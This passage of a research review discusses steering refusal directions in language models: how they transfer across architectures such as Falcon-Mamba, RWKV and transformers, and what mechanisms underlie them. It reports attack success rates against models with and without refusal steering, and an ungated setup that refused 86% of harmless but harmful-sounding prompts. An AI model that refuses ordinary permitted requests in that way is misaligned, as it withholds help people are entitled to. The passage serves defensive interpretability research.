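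Bosco and Srinivasan's *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) returned to the difference of means, using it to strengthen refusal in four kinds of language model. In Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers, one type of attack succeeded 98% of the time without steering and 5% with it. The effect was weaker in RWKV, where success fell from 47.5% to 27.5%. Falcon-Mamba needed a gate to control when steering was applied. Without the gate, it refused 86% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 12% when the gate was in place or steering was off. But returning a standard refusal whenever the gate opened protected the model equally well, so the experiment is better evidence that the direction affects refusal than that steering along it is a useful defence.

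They also found that they had to estimate the direction from a layer's new output, before the model adds it to the running total from earlier layers. Where they then added the direction made little difference. A direction estimated from the running total made Falcon-Mamba produce repetitive text at the strengths they used, although it could work within a narrow range of lower strengths.

This advice doesn't fit every model, since *SHIFT* takes its vectors from a block's full output and Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from the residual stream.

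### Three meanings of "transfer"

A claim that steering transfers from one model to another can mean three things: the same method works in both, a vector from one works in the other, or steering works for the same reason in both. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

Taking the difference between two sets of activations and adding it to a model's activations is the part of the method with the best evidence of carrying over. It works in image and music generators, vision-language models and several kinds of language model. It fails when the comparison doesn't isolate the intended property, for example when the runs being compared also differ in the agent's position.

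A vector usually transfers only between closely related models or inputs. Vectors transferred well between two versions of Flux, and refusal directions from text worked on images after a correction. Shnaidman and colleagues found that, within the same model, a refusal direction from English prompts also worked in Chinese, and vice versa. When they copied the direction into Llama 3, an ordinary language model, it had no effect.

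They conclude that the way a model represents refusal depends on its architecture. A simpler explanation is that two separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. If one stores refusal along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), copying the direction from one to the other will not affect refusal, even if the two representations are otherwise identical. Copying the direction between two separately trained ordinary language models would help test this.

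Bosco and Srinivasan provide evidence for the simpler explanation. They ran the same prompts through a transformer and Falcon-Mamba, then found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. A rotation can't reshape the space, so it can't create a refusal direction that wasn't already there. Once rotated, the transformer's refusal direction controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba about as well as Falcon-Mamba's own. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts instead, a harm detector transferred with it did no better than chance. They did not test masked diffusion models, so those may still be different.

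A transferred direction can also be useful when labelled examples are scarce. In one test, a direction from Llama 3.1 was aligned to Falcon-Mamba using a few labelled examples. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 74.2% of harmful prompts of a kind absent from those examples, compared with 62.8% for a new direction built from the same examples.

There is much less evidence that steering works for the same reason in different models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how refusal vectors act in transformers. Attention determines which tokens to draw on and what information to take from them. When they froze the choice of tokens, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so it works mainly by changing the information taken. This explanation can't apply as it stands to Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, although the same steering method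 works there.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, raise a similar problem. Barez and colleagues point out that an edit at one layer can change which networks the later layers use. This makes it hard to separate the edit's direct effect from the effect of the new route.

Even in ordinary language models, a steering vector may produce the right behaviour without recreating the model's normal internal state for that behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors in two models were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activations between tasks. Steering at the natural size had almost no effect, and neither did replacing the activation at the steered layer with the model's normal activation for the target task. The activation value that redirected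 the maze-playing agent was also far larger than the one real cheese produces.

The paper proposes a stricter test, which checks whether later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning. A model specially trained to track a changing value passed this test by applying the next operation to the edited value. The Sokoban agent comes close to passing, since it worked out its remaining moves from an edited plan.
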